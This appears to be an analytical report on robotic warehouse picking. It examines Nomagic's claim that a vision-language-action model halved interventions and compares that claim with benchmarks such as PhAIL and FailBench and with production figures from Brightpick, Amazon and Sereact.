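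Even here, part of the gain came from practice on the particular task. Before the test, the agent could experiment with one version of each task, start over when it failed and store what worked. On one group of tasks with swapped positions, it succeeded 87% of the time with this memory and 31% without it.

The agent is too slow for routine picking. In one set of runs, planning averaged almost nine minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the system on real robots but reported no success rates for those demonstrations.

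Nomagic worked in the opposite order, adding a VLA to existing software. The experiment still shows that how a system uses a VLA can matter as much as the VLA's training. If Nomagic improved the rules for when to call the model and when to retry, that could explain part of the halving without any contribution from the Library of Chaos.

### Spot against unnamed rivals

Nomagic's own evidence for mastering one task first comes mainly from Spot, its system for counting items in pharmacy orders. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Wulfmeier report that Spot detects more than 98% of orders with a missing or extra item. Its false-alert rate is below 0.8%, compared with more than 8% for the strongest general models in Nomagic's test.

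Spot is due to check 150,000 orders a day, and Nomagic says roughly 1% of orders are usually faulty. The table shows what the two false-alert rates would mean at that volume, assuming both systems detect 98% of errors.

| | Spot | A general model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders caught | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| Faulty orders missed | 30 | 30 |
| False alerts | About 1,200 | About 11,900 |
| Share of alerts that are real errors | 55% | 11% |

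If a person needs one minute to check a box, false alerts would take about 20 hours of work a day with Spot and about 200 with the general model. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore determine whether automation saves money, which supports Nomagic's case.

Spot took about a year to develop. The team collected the orders Spot got wrong, labelled them and trained it on them, and redesigned the model to handle items that are mostly hidden. Surprisingly, the team also found that the general models detected far fewer errors when they were given the list of what should be in the box, apparently because they tended to report that the contents matched it. Spot uses the list too, but only to settle ambiguous cases.

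The comparison shows that the general models Nomagic tried, as it used them, weren't good enough for this job, but it doesn't rule out general models altogether. Nomagic doesn't name the models, so nobody can repeat the test or check whether newer ones do better. It also doesn't give the number of orders or the general models' detection rate at 8% false alerts. Either rate means little without the other, because any such system can raise fewer false alerts by missing more errors.

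The main problem with the comparison is that Spot had a year of training on pharmacy orders, while the general models apparently had none. A fairer comparison would use a general model trained on the same images. That would test whether Nomagic's specialised design matters or whether the data alone explains the result. If the data alone explains it, the finding would support the value of deployment, but any company with similar recordings could match the result.

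Spot passed a final acceptance test before its large-scale deployment. If the customer helped set the conditions, the test is better evidence that Spot works than Nomagic's own benchmark is. But it is evidence only about counting, and a robot that sees an object correctly can still fail when it touches it.

### The shoebox gripper

Wulfmeier proposes a test that does involve touch. Nomagic plans to adapt its models to the gripper of the Shoebox Picker, the robot that lifts two-piece shoeboxes without losing the lid. He calls this a first, direct test of how well experience carries over from one configuration to another.

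Shoebox picking is a sensible test. Nomagic (2026) estimated in June that shoeboxes make up about 20% of items in online fashion, and ordinary suction or mechanical grippers can't handle the two-piece kind well. Only the tool changes, so the test wouldn't mix a new gripper with a new robot arm. Nomagic said its Shoebox Picker will handle 98% of the shoebox products at Zalando, at 450 an hour. Both figures are promises about the product, and neither would show that the VLA had learned anything from other warehouses.

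To show that, Nomagic would need a comparison like the one by Lin and colleagues. It could take two copies of the same general model, train only one on its warehouse recordings, and then train both on the same small set of shoebox recordings. If the copy with warehouse experience needed 50 examples to reach a given success rate and the other needed 500, the experience would have carried over. If both needed about the same number, the recordings would be useful mainly for the tool used to make them, and Nomagic would have to collect new ones for each new tool.

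The comparison should also include a model trained in simulation. One candidate is NVIDIA's GraspGen-X, which learned from billions of simulated grasps and is meant to work with any gripper it is shown. If such a model handled shoeboxes as well as one trained on years of warehouse data, Nomagic's fleet would be a smaller advantage than Wulfmeier thinks, at least for choosing a grasp. Keeping the lid on while the box moves would be a harder test for the simulation, because it depends on friction and small deformations that Goldberg considers difficult to model. Nomagic does not appear to have published results from the shoebox test yet.

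## Benchmarks run on real robots

Nomagic has not published a success rate for its VLA, but other groups have for theirs. The closest match to warehouse work is PhAIL, the Physical AI Leaderboard, in which a real robot arm moves items from one bin to another. Positronic Robotics, which develops open-source software for robots, launched it on 31 March 2026 with the press release *Is Physical AI Ready?*. Arkhangelskiy (2026) published the full method and a new analysis in *PhAIL* in May. The leaderboard accepts new models, so its current scores may differ from those in the two publications, which date from spring 2026.

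### Bin-to-bin picking

The robot is a Franka Research 3, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper, a wrist camera and an over-the-shoulder camera. An operator fills one bin with wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries, and the robot must move them one at a time into a second bin. It gets 30 seconds per item, so a typical run with eight items lasts up to four minutes. The operator steps in only to stop something unsafe, such as the robot pushing a bin off the table.

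A scheduler picks a model at random for each run, and the operator doesn't know which one is in control. An operator who knew might unintentionally arrange the items more conveniently for one model or stop another sooner. Positronic publishes video and sensor data from every run, so outsiders can check the scores.

Three of the four models were VLAs: π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA. The fourth, ACT, is a 2023 design that takes no written instructions and had no earlier training on other tasks. None could do the job without training for it, so Positronic trained all four on the same 449 demonstrations (about 13 hours), mostly with the developers' default settings. The May analysis covers 599 runs by the models and 396 by a person steering the same arm.

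Positronic's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, lists these scores from March 2026:

| | Units per hour (UPH) | Share of items moved | Mean time between failures or assists (MTBF/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
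| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

A person needs 2.7 seconds per item by hand and 11 seconds, about four times as long, when steering the robot arm. The best model, π0.5, needs 56 seconds, about five times as long as a person steering the arm. At 64 items an hour, it would be too slow to replace the classical stack, which picked up to 200 an hour at Brack.Alltron in 2023.

MTBF/A is a poor guide here to how often a robot needs help, although it looks like the measure closest to Nomagic's claim. The launch post's statement that the best model needs a person every four minutes is based on MTBF/A. However, the formula in the May paper counts every item not delivered in time as a failure, and each model ran out of time in 64% to 89% of its runs. If almost every run ends in a failure and a typical run lasts four minutes, MTBF/A will be close to four minutes. Arkhangelskiy shows that a longer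 time limit gives the same model a longer MTBF/A.

The operator actually intervened less often, making a safety stop in roughly 3% to 5% of runs with π0.5 and GR00T. Lost items would be a bigger problem in a warehouse. Depending on the model, 3.5% to 5.7% of items ended up outside the work area, where the robot couldn't retrieve them. At 200 picks an hour, someone would have to retrieve 7 to 11 items an hour.

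The models did best with the items that had the most training demonstrations. On average, they moved 50% of the spoons after training on 340 minutes of demonstrations, but only 27% of the batteries after about 130 minutes. More data probably helps, but four kinds of item are a small sample, and spoons may be easier to grip. Positronic also used spoons while developing the task, which may have raised the results for spoons.

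### A curve instead of a single score

Arkhangelskiy's preferred measure is a curve, $F(t)$, which gives the chance that the robot delivers an item within $t$ seconds:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

$T$ is the time one item takes, counted from the previous delivery. Suppose the robot delivers items 20 and 70 seconds into a run, knocks a third off the table and is still trying to deliver a fourth when the run ends at 240 seconds. The deliveries count as 20 and 50 seconds. The lost item counts as infinitely long, because extra time would not bring it back. The unfinished item counts as "at least 170 seconds". Arkhangelskiy includes such incomplete times using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method in medical research for including patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

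A fast robot's curve rises early, and a reliable robot's curve ends close to 1. To get one number from the curve, Arkhangelskiy calculates the average time per item, with every time capped at 240 seconds:

$$\text{RMST} = \int_0^{240} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

In the May 2026 analysis, restricted mean survival time (RMST) was 10.5 seconds for a person steering the arm, 77.2 for GR00T, 77.7 for π0.5, 100.9 for ACT and 165.8 for SmolVLA. The best models took about seven times as long as a person using the same arm.

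The winner depends on how one summarises the curve. GR00T has the lowest average time by half a second. π0.5 comes first if one compares each model with the person on each of the four kinds of item and averages the ratios. ACT has the highest chance that a randomly chosen pick is faster than one of the person's, at 13%, compared with about 10% for π0.5 and GR00T. ACT has more quick successes but falls behind on the slower picks. For Nomagic's edge cases, the end of the curve matters more than the beginning, because even a slow success means that a person doesn't have to be called.

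The choice of tasks can change a ranking too. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. The model did well on tasks requiring general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. With a few more precision tasks, another model could have ranked first.

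### Why 10 to 25 trials are too few

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most used 10 to 20 trials per test. None reported confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 40% to 89%. With 14 of 20, it still runs from 48% to 86%. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives an example in which a 90% success rate over 70 trials has an interval of 80.5% to 95.9%.

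Comparing two similar models takes many more trials. Suppose both models attempt the same $N$ set-ups, and let $p_d$ be the share of set-ups in which one succeeds and the other fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ between their success rates, researchers need about

$$N \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.84\sqrt{p_d - \Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For a difference of 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 310 set-ups if the models disagree on 10% of them and about 780 if they disagree on 25%. Arkhangelskiy gives 600 to 1,500, which matches these figures if one counts both models' trials.

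Comparing whole curves requires fewer runs because it uses the time of every pick, not just the number of successes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical gap between two curves, which Arkhangelskiy averages over the four kinds of item. In repeated random samples from the data, this test detected the difference between GR00T and ACT at least 80% of the time with 25 runs per item, and between π0.5 and ACT with 30 runs per item. It never reliably separated π0.5 from GR00T. Even with this better test, 25 runs for each of the four kinds of item add up to 100 runs per model, far more than the usual number.

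None of these samples is large enough to show that a robot is ready for a warehouse. To demonstrate 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, a robot would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

More runs also wouldn't correct for differences in the set-up. Positronic varied which side of the table the camera and the receiving bin were on. When they were on opposite sides, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view, and the share of items GR00T moved fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, while the share for π0.5 fell only from 51.1% to 45.0%. The change in layout was enough to reverse their ranking. Nomagic can choose where to put its cameras, but a VLA this sensitive might need new training at each site.

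### Choosing the right object

PhAIL tests one kind of item at a time, so the robot never has to choose between products. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested that choice, though in simulation and not on a real robot. Their simulated arm faced an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and received an instruction to grasp one of them. At first, each object stayed within its own small area of the table. The researchers then enlarged these areas, and finally they let the objects lie anywhere. They trained the models separately for each arrangement and ran 100 trials per test. These are SmolVLA's results from February 2026:

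| Where each object could lie | Held the right object at the end | Gripped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own area, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Its own area, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Its own area, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere in 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that VLAs keep the skill of grasping but lose track of which object to grasp. Their results support only part of this. With medium and large areas, the arm nearly always ended up near the right object but gripped nothing in about half of the trials, so missed grasps caused most of the failures. When objects could lie anywhere, the arm rarely gripped anything. Even with only one object to choose from, SmolVLA succeeded in just 15% of trials.

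A separate experiment supports the paper's conclusion much better. During training, each object appeared in only three of five small areas. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of trials with objects in familiar areas and in none with objects in the other two. In the unfamiliar areas, it still gripped something in 31% of trials but ended near the right object in only 2%. The model had apparently learned where each object usually was rather than what it looked like.

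More data did not solve the problem. With objects anywhere on the table, SmolVLA did no better after 100,000 demonstrations than after 10,000. The larger π0.5 improved from 4% to 6%, though the researchers trained only its action expert and left the backbone unchanged, which may have limited its improvement. *APT* (2026) instead presents a way of pretraining the action expert so that the robot follows instructions better, and includes tests in which the robot has to pick a named object from among others.

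A bin at Brack.Alltron can hold eight different products, so a VLA with this weakness might go to the compartment where a problem usually occurs instead of the one named in the instruction. Recordings from a working warehouse should reduce that risk if the same product turns up in different compartments over time. The classical stack already locates the right compartment for each order, so it could also keep the arm within that compartment. The barcode scan would detect that the arm had picked up the wrong item, but not that it had pushed down the wrong box.

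### Failures that keep coming back

Choosing the wrong object or task was a smaller problem in tests with a real two-armed robot. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, compared ACT, π0 and two other VLAs on household tasks such as unzipping a bag. They classified 180 failures, some of them from simulated trials:

| Failure | Share | Example |
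|---|---|---|
| Misaligned grasp | 32% | The gripper closes just beside the sponge |
| Badly timed or misplaced release | 18% | The sponge lands on the rim of the pot |
| Errors that build up during a long task | 15% | A crooked first fold spoils the rest of the folding |
| Wrong task or object | 10% | The robot should put the sponge in the pot but starts cleaning a dish |

They attributed the remaining quarter to problems inside the models, such as misjudged depth.

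Misaligned grasps were often off by less than a centimetre. A suction cup can tolerate that error on a large flat box, but on a small packet it might miss the surface or catch an edge. When the robot only has to push a box down, a badly timed release doesn't matter, but accumulating errors do, because the arm may need many short movements and can block the camera's view.

π0 succeeded in 72% of trials with familiar objects in familiar places, 67% when the objects had moved and 59% when they were also new to it. ACT fell from 48% to 18% and then to 6%. Both models trained on each task separately with the same kind of demonstrations, so π0's broad pretraining probably explains some of its advantage with new objects. This is encouraging for a warehouse where products keep changing. The exact rates need some caution, though. Zhang and colleagues describe 50 trials per test, but several of their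 results, such as 87%, are impossible with 50 trials.

### Judging whether the robot succeeded

A fallback system like Nomagic's also has to determine whether the VLA has solved the problem. If it gets this wrong, it may return a bin to the grid with a box still sticking out, or call a person unnecessarily.

Many robotics researchers now leave such judgements to a vision-language model, which receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, tested 13 of these models in September 2026. They used 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 1,597 of them with real robots and 600 in simulation. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of two rates:

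$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes judged correctly}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures judged correctly}}{\text{all failures}}\right)$$

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and so does giving the same answer every time. Ordinary accuracy can be high for a model that always gives the same answer, if that answer is usually right. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, labelled all 30 failures in one group as failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes, so its balanced accuracy was 0.53. In its developers' test, where about 80% of the attempts were failures, its ordinary accuracy was 81%, little more than it would have got by always answering "failure".

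Suppose that Nomagic's VLA resolves 83 of 100 cases, as in the earlier arithmetic, and that a checker correctly judges 77% of the successes and 77% of the failures. The checker would send a person 19 solved cases and 13 real failures, and miss the other 4 failures. People would handle 32 cases instead of 17. If cases like these made up 60% of all stops, total interventions would fall by 41% instead of by half, not counting any problems caused by the four missed failures.

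The models did well on tasks that only required identifying which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success often depended on whether two parts had made contact. They also tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma-4-31B, the second-best model, described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues improved Gemini's score by 2.3 percentage points just by cropping the video to the relevant part. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

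Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on 80 runs from PhAIL. This was probably an easy group, because 61 of its 67 failures ran out of time, which would often have left items in the first bin. The score is also uncertain because only 13 runs succeeded.

Nomagic doesn't have to rely on a general model for these checks, since its depth cameras and barcode scanners can do some of them. The figures it reports for Spot correspond to a balanced accuracy of almost 0.99, though counting items is a much narrower job. In *FailBench*, all five detectors trained specifically on robot failures scored below the general models they started from, some slightly and others clearly. But one of them, Guardian, beat its starting model on the two collections from its own developers. A checker trained on Nomagic's bins could therefore work well there and still fail elsewhere.

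### How far the results apply to Nomagic

PhAIL measures how well publicly available VLAs do the whole job with little training and no help, so low scores don't mean that robots in general are bad at picking. In a 2026 review of robot abilities, the research group Epoch AI calls warehouse picking the clearest example of robots handling objects reliably, because companies can design the surroundings around the robot.

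Nomagic's robots have several advantages over that set-up. They can change tools and use suction, which suits flat boxes better than a two-fingered gripper does. Nomagic has far more recordings of its task than the 13 hours in PhAIL, though most presumably show the classical stack controlling the robots. Physical Intelligence has also released newer models since π0.5.

The software that connects a model to the robot also affects results. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With better software, the same model succeeded in all 10 and took 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the difference is large. A VLA might gain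 less, because Astra is a general model and much of the time it saved was waiting time between commands.

Nomagic also uses its VLA differently. The model handles only selected edge cases and can work on them slowly. Those cases may be harder than moving a spoon, since the classical stack has already failed at some of them. PhAIL's scores are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how well Nomagic's model performs.

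The benchmarks still give a sense of how good Nomagic's model would have to be. π0.5 moved about half of its items. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with that success rate could halve the kinds of intervention it targeted, but halving all interventions would require a higher success rate or help from other improvements.

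## Records from other robots in production

Companies that sell or operate picking robots report much higher success rates in working warehouses than π0.5 achieved in PhAIL. But these companies count their own results, and they may define a success or an intervention differently from one another.

### A VLA that makes the second attempt

Brightpick's robots drive around a warehouse and pick items straight from the storage totes. The company divides the work much as Nomagic does. According to Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?*, a neural network with 30 million parameters makes the first attempt at every pick. It runs on the robot, which keeps it fast, and succeeds more than 98% of the time. When it fails, a VLA takes over. The VLA has a backbone of 3 billion parameters and an action expert of 300 million, and it runs on a server in the warehouse that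 communicates with the robots over Wi-Fi. Brightpick reports that the two models together succeed on over 99.7% of picks.

In 1,000 picks, a model that succeeds exactly 98% of the time fails 20 times. If the final success rate is 99.7%, only three of those picks are still unsolved after the second stage, which has therefore rescued 17 of the 20:

$$\frac{0.997 - 0.98}{1 - 0.98} = 0.85$$

The result is approximate because Brightpick gives both rates as minimums. If the small model succeeded 98.5% of the time, the second stage would have resolved 80% of its failures. If only the final rate were higher, at 99.8%, the second stage would have resolved 90%.

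Brightpick's system is the closest published parallel to Nomagic's. At both companies, specialised models do routine work, a VLA takes over when something goes wrong, and a person steps in if the VLA fails. By the earlier formula for fallback systems, a VLA that resolved 85% of its cases would halve all stops if those cases had previously caused about 59% of stops. Brightpick's figures therefore make Nomagic's halving plausible, even if it refers to all robot-caused interventions, not just the targeted kinds.

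Nomagic's VLA could well get harder cases than Brightpick's, though. Brightpick's VLA gets every failed first attempt, and a slightly different grasp would presumably fix many of those. Nomagic's classical stack can try a new strategy by itself before a case reaches the VLA.

A failed pick also has milder consequences at Brightpick. If the VLA fails too, a remote operator guides the robot, or the robot drives the tote to a station where a person picks the item by hand. At 99.7%, that happens about once in 333 picks, but a trip to the station requires one manual pick and doesn't leave a robot idle.

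Brightpick's page is undated and doesn't give the number of picks, the sites or the kinds of goods behind its rates. It also doesn't report what would have happened if the small model had tried again. Second attempts often work because the item has shifted or the camera has taken a better picture. Amazon has published figures that give a rough idea of how often they work.

### Amazon's retries, and the picks it leaves to people

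*Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes an Amazon robot that takes ordered items out of fabric shelves. Elastic bands hold the items in, so one arm lifts the bands while another pulls the item onto a conveyor with a suction cup. The system uses several learned models to recognise items and judge distances, but engineers designed its movements, so it isn't a VLA. It worked at one station of an active warehouse from October 2024 to March 2025, for about six hours each weekday, and processed more than 12,000 requests.

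Amazon's team labelled each attempt by hand, which allowed a detailed count for January to March 2025:

| What happened to the request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The robot extracted the item | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| The robot tried and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| The software found no safe way to pick the item | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| The robot could not open the elastic bands | 117 | 1.8% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

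Park and colleagues report that the robot succeeded in 90.9% of its 5,157 attempted extractions. Those successes were 71.5% of all the requests that reached the robot. Both figures are correct, but a company could give a very different impression of the same robot by publishing only one of them.

Amazon's software had already filtered these requests. Before assigning a shelf to the robot, it uses photographs of the shelf to check whether the robot could identify the item, reach it with a suction cup and pull it out past any obstacles. Items that fail the check go to people. Without this filter, the robot's software failed to plan a pick for more than 60% of requests. The robot is designed to handle up to 80% of customer requests. If it accepted that many and performed as it did in early 2025, it would complete about 57% of all customer requests.

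People also pick the items that the robot abandons, because the shelf moves on to a manual station. Nobody has to free the robot, so most of these cases would probably not count as interventions under a narrow definition. A robot could have a very low intervention rate and still leave more than a quarter of its assigned items for people to pick.

A camera on the arm tracks the items as they move, and if the suction cup slips off, the software retries with a new grasp planned at the item's new position. Of the 5,157 attempts, 4,447 succeeded without correction. The system, which doesn't use a VLA, corrected 243 of the remaining 710, or 34%.

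Pulling items sideways out of a crowded shelf is probably harder than lifting them from a tote, so the 34% can't just be subtracted from Brightpick's 85%. But the 34% does suggest that some of the 85% comes from having a second try rather than from the VLA. Brightpick could find out how much by randomly giving half of the failed picks back to the small model.

Most of Amazon's failed attempts were harmless. In 65% of them the item stayed on the shelf, and in 26% the robot pulled out more than one item. The robot damaged something only seven times. Park and colleagues had improved it by repeatedly fixing whichever failure was most common, and they expect this to work less well as the remaining causes of failure become more specialised. Nomagic makes much the same argument for using a VLA.

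The Amazon team has also begun testing learned movements. Its first models, trained in simulation, did about as well on real robots as the hand-designed routines and could recover from some near failures. The team also found it could recreate real failures in simulation and train a model on them. This approach, like Wulfmeier's, relies on deployment to discover rare cases, but the model gets much of its practice in simulation.

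### A comparison with the counts included

The 2023 paper by Li and colleagues on Amazon's package-sorting robots is a good example of how to publish a production comparison. Besides the large test of six ranking methods, it reports a simpler test with about 180,000 picks. Both versions of the software prioritized packages with nothing on top of them. The old version used hand-written rules to choose among those packages and their possible grasps, and the new one used a model that predicted each grasp's chance of success.

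Li and colleagues count a pick as a failure if the robot doesn't get the package from the conveyor belt to the mobile robot that carries it away. The old version failed in 4,444 of 89,162 picks and the new one in 3,427 of 90,127. The failure rate fell by 23.7%, from 4.98% to 3.80%.

Readers can use these counts to calculate the uncertainty in the reduction. If the failures were independent, the formula for comparing two rates gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 27%. The paper mistakenly lists 87,700 successes for the new version, which is 1,000 too many to fit the total, but the success rate printed beside them is correct.

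Amazon published all this without releasing its software. Nomagic could do the same for its claimed halving of interventions by publishing the number of picks and interventions with the VLA on and with it off, along with its definition of an intervention.

### One intervention in 53,000 picks, or in 350

Sereact, a company in Stuttgart, reports by far the lowest intervention rate. Its robots run Cortex, which the company describes as a VLA. When it announced $110 million in new funding in April 2026, Sereact said that more than 200 of its systems were live in Europe and had completed over a billion picks. According to the announcement, reprinted in MassRobotics' *Cortex 2*, "One pick in roughly every 53,000 needs remote human help." The announcement does not define the rate further.

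Robotics & Automation News published the same text on 27 April. The Robot Report's *Sereact gets Series B funding to expand Cortex 2.0 robot brain* (2026), published the same day, attributed the figure to Sereact. All these reports rely on Sereact's own count.

Other pages about the same robots report a much higher rate of human input. A profile on the trade site Expo21XX, online by December 2025, gives about one input per 300 to 400 picks. *AI robotic picking systems*, by Körber, which installs Sereact's technology in its customers' warehouses, gives the same rate. At 200 picks an hour, a robot would have a 96% chance of getting through a ten-hour shift without help if it stopped once in 53,000 picks, but less than a 1% chance if it stopped once in 350.

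The two rates differ by a factor of about 150. This is more likely because they count different things than because Sereact improved that much between December and April, which would have required halving the rate more than seven times. "Remote human help" excludes a worker who walks over to the robot, and it may exclude items that the robot sets aside for someone to pick by hand. The higher rate may include both. Alternatively, the older figure may have been a cautious promise to new customers and the newer one an average over many established sites. Neither Sereact nor Körber explains the difference.

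One in 350 is close to the one in 333 implied by Brightpick's success rate. Because two companies' figures agree, it is the more believable estimate of how often a pick needs any human help. The figure of 53,000 could still be correct for remote calls alone.

Some of Sereact's other numbers are also hard to reconcile. A billion picks on 200 systems would average five million per system. Expo21XX gives the normal speed as 250 to 300 or more picks an hour, and at 300 an hour, five million picks would take almost two years of continuous work. Yet Sereact had reported only a little over 100 systems in September 2025. Some systems may contain several robots or work much faster, but the total looks high. *Cortex 2.0* (Amer, Bankovic and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper from April 2026, the same month as the announcement, gives a lower count of over 500 million interactions for the fleet.

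### What Sereact's tests add

Amer and colleagues at Sereact define an intervention much more carefully than the announcement does, though only for laboratory tests. They counted one when the robot had a dangerous collision, kept repeating a movement without progress, or left the objects in a state from which it couldn't continue.

They tested Cortex 2.0, a new version that plans before it moves. A world model generates several possible continuations of the scene, and a scoring model rates each of them:

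$$S = \Delta p - \lambda\rho + \beta d$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the predicted progress towards finishing the task, $\rho$ is the predicted probability of a failure along the way, and $d$ is the predicted probability of success. $\lambda$ and $\beta$ weight the two probabilities. The VLA then produces movements that follow the highest-scoring continuation.

More planning made the robot more reliable but slower. With one imagined continuation, it succeeded 96.2% of the time and took 0.31 seconds per step. With 30, it succeeded 99.6% of the time but took 9.2 seconds per step. That delay would be practical only for a VLA reserved for rare cases, like Nomagic's.

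Cortex 2.0 needed no interventions in any of the four main tests, which used only two imagined continuations. In one test, the robot had to sort boxes of products and trash into two bins, and π0.5 needed 53 interventions over ten boxes. Cortex 2.0 still failed in 5% of its sorting operations in that test. Intervention counts don't include mistakes such as throwing a product into the trash bin, because the robot can carry on without help.

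These tests had only 10 to 16 trials each, too few to confirm the rate of one intervention in 53,000 picks. A robot would need to make about 160,000 picks without an intervention to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. Sereact announced Cortex 2 as the successor to "today's Cortex", so the fleet's record mostly comes from earlier versions.

Amer and colleagues write that their model reaches 99% success after continued operation on a task. At that rate, 53,000 attempts would include about 530 failures, only one of which would lead to a remote call. This is possible if the robot resolves nearly all of the others by retrying, but some presumably need help from a person on site.

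How often a VLA recovers from a failure is a better guide to what it can do in difficult cases. *Learning from execution*, an essay from Air Street Press, one of Sereact's investors, reports tests of earlier versions in live picking, shoebox opening and returns handling. After a first failure, a VLA that had learned only by imitation recovered about 45% of the time. Cortex 1.5 recovered about 65% of the time and Cortex 1.6 about 80%, close to the 85% calculated for Brightpick.

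Between the last two versions, Cortex 1.5 and 1.6, the share of failures that the robot couldn't recover from fell 43%, from 35% to 20%. Cortex 1.5 had learned from whether each attempt succeeded and from corrections that people triggered. Cortex 1.6 also learned from a running assessment of how stable and risky each attempt was. If the essay's figures are right, better training can nearly halve the share of failures a robot can't resolve, which makes Nomagic's result less surprising. The essay doesn't give the number of attempts, and its publisher has a financial interest in Sereact.

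Sereact's customers have praised its robots but have not published intervention rates. In Tech.eu's *Meet Cortex* (September 2025), a product manager at Daimler Truck says the technology can "operate completely autonomously without human intervention". Taken literally, that contradicts every rate Sereact has published. An engineer at the Dutch online retailer Bol says, more usefully, that the robot handles the full range of more than 500,000 SKUs "without cherry-picking". If so, Sereact is not keeping its intervention rate low at Bol by excluding difficult products.

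### Was Nomagic first?

Wulfmeier writes that Nomagic has deployed "what we believe is the world's first item-manipulation VLA in production". Kahn reports a milder claim, that Nomagic is among the first companies in the world to run VLAs in live production. The Next Web also reports Nomagic's remark that no rival's deployed VLAs reach 99.9% on their own, which implies that rivals had deployed some.

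Tech.eu reported in September 2025 that Sereact's Cortex, which it described as a VLA, was in over 100 systems. Nomagic first announced a VLA at a customer's warehouse eight months later, in May 2026, and claimed in July that a VLA had halved robot-caused interventions. Brightpick's page is undated, so it doesn't show whether Brightpick preceded either company.

Amer and colleagues describe the original Cortex as a VLA, with a vision-language model that identifies objects and subtasks and a flow-matching part that generates the movements. Tech.eu says more vaguely that Cortex produces "abstract task expressions", which the system then translates into movements for each type of robot. If conventional software did the translating in most of those 100 systems, Nomagic could reasonably argue that Cortex was not a true VLA in 2025.

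Sereact would be even further ahead if the term VLA covered every picking robot that uses a language model. MassRobotics' *Sereact opens Massachusetts headquarters in U.S. expansion* dates PickGPT, an earlier Sereact model that combined large language models with computer vision, to 2023. But that looser definition would include systems very different from Nomagic's.

"Item-manipulation" might be meant to exclude VLAs that only pick things up, but it wouldn't exclude Sereact's, which opened shoeboxes and handled returns in live operations during the tests described in the Air Street essay. Without a date for the essay, the order is unproven, but those tests used Cortex 1.6, so they probably took place before Sereact presented Cortex 2.0 in April 2026.

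Whether Nomagic was first also depends on what "production" means. If it means paid work in a customer's warehouse, Nomagic and Sereact both qualify, and Sereact was earlier. If the VLA has to do most of the routine picking, Nomagic doesn't qualify, because it uses the VLA only for selected edge cases. Nomagic might still be the first to add a VLA to an older picking system just to resolve such cases, though Brightpick could have a competing claim.

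"Among the first" is therefore well supported. "The world's first" is probably wrong, unless Sereact and Tech.eu misdescribed what was running in 2025.

The two companies now also share customers. Robotics 24/7's *Sereact scales AI-powered robotics deployment with Arvato across three sites* reports that the logistics contractor Arvato has six Sereact robots and that those at two sites pick from AutoStore bins, as Nomagic's do at Brack.Alltron. Teradyne Robotics (2026), whose subsidiary Universal Robots makes the arms, announced in October that Sereact's system was processing returned clothes at Zalando sites in Germany and Poland. Arvato may be best placed to compare the two companies, since it could count interventions by the same definition on similar work, but it does not appear to have published a comparison.

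The table lists the main figures. None has a published check by anyone without a stake in the system.

| System | Measure | Figure | Source | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomagic, VLA with classical stack | Fall in robot-caused interventions | About half | Nomagic, in Kahn | None |
| Brightpick, small model | Successful first attempts | Over 98% | Brightpick | None |
| Brightpick, with VLA retry | Picks completed by the robot | Over 99.7% | Brightpick | None |
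| Sereact Cortex | Picks per remote intervention | About 53,000 | Sereact, in MassRobotics | None |
| Sereact Cortex | Picks per human intervention | 300 to 400 | Körber, a partner | None |
| Sereact Cortex 1.6 | Recoveries after a first failure | About 80% | Air Street Press, an investor | None |
| Amazon Vulcan Pick | Successful extraction attempts | 90.9% of 5,157 | Park and colleagues | None, but counts published |
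| Amazon package robots | Fall in failed picks | 23.7% | Li and colleagues | None, but counts published |
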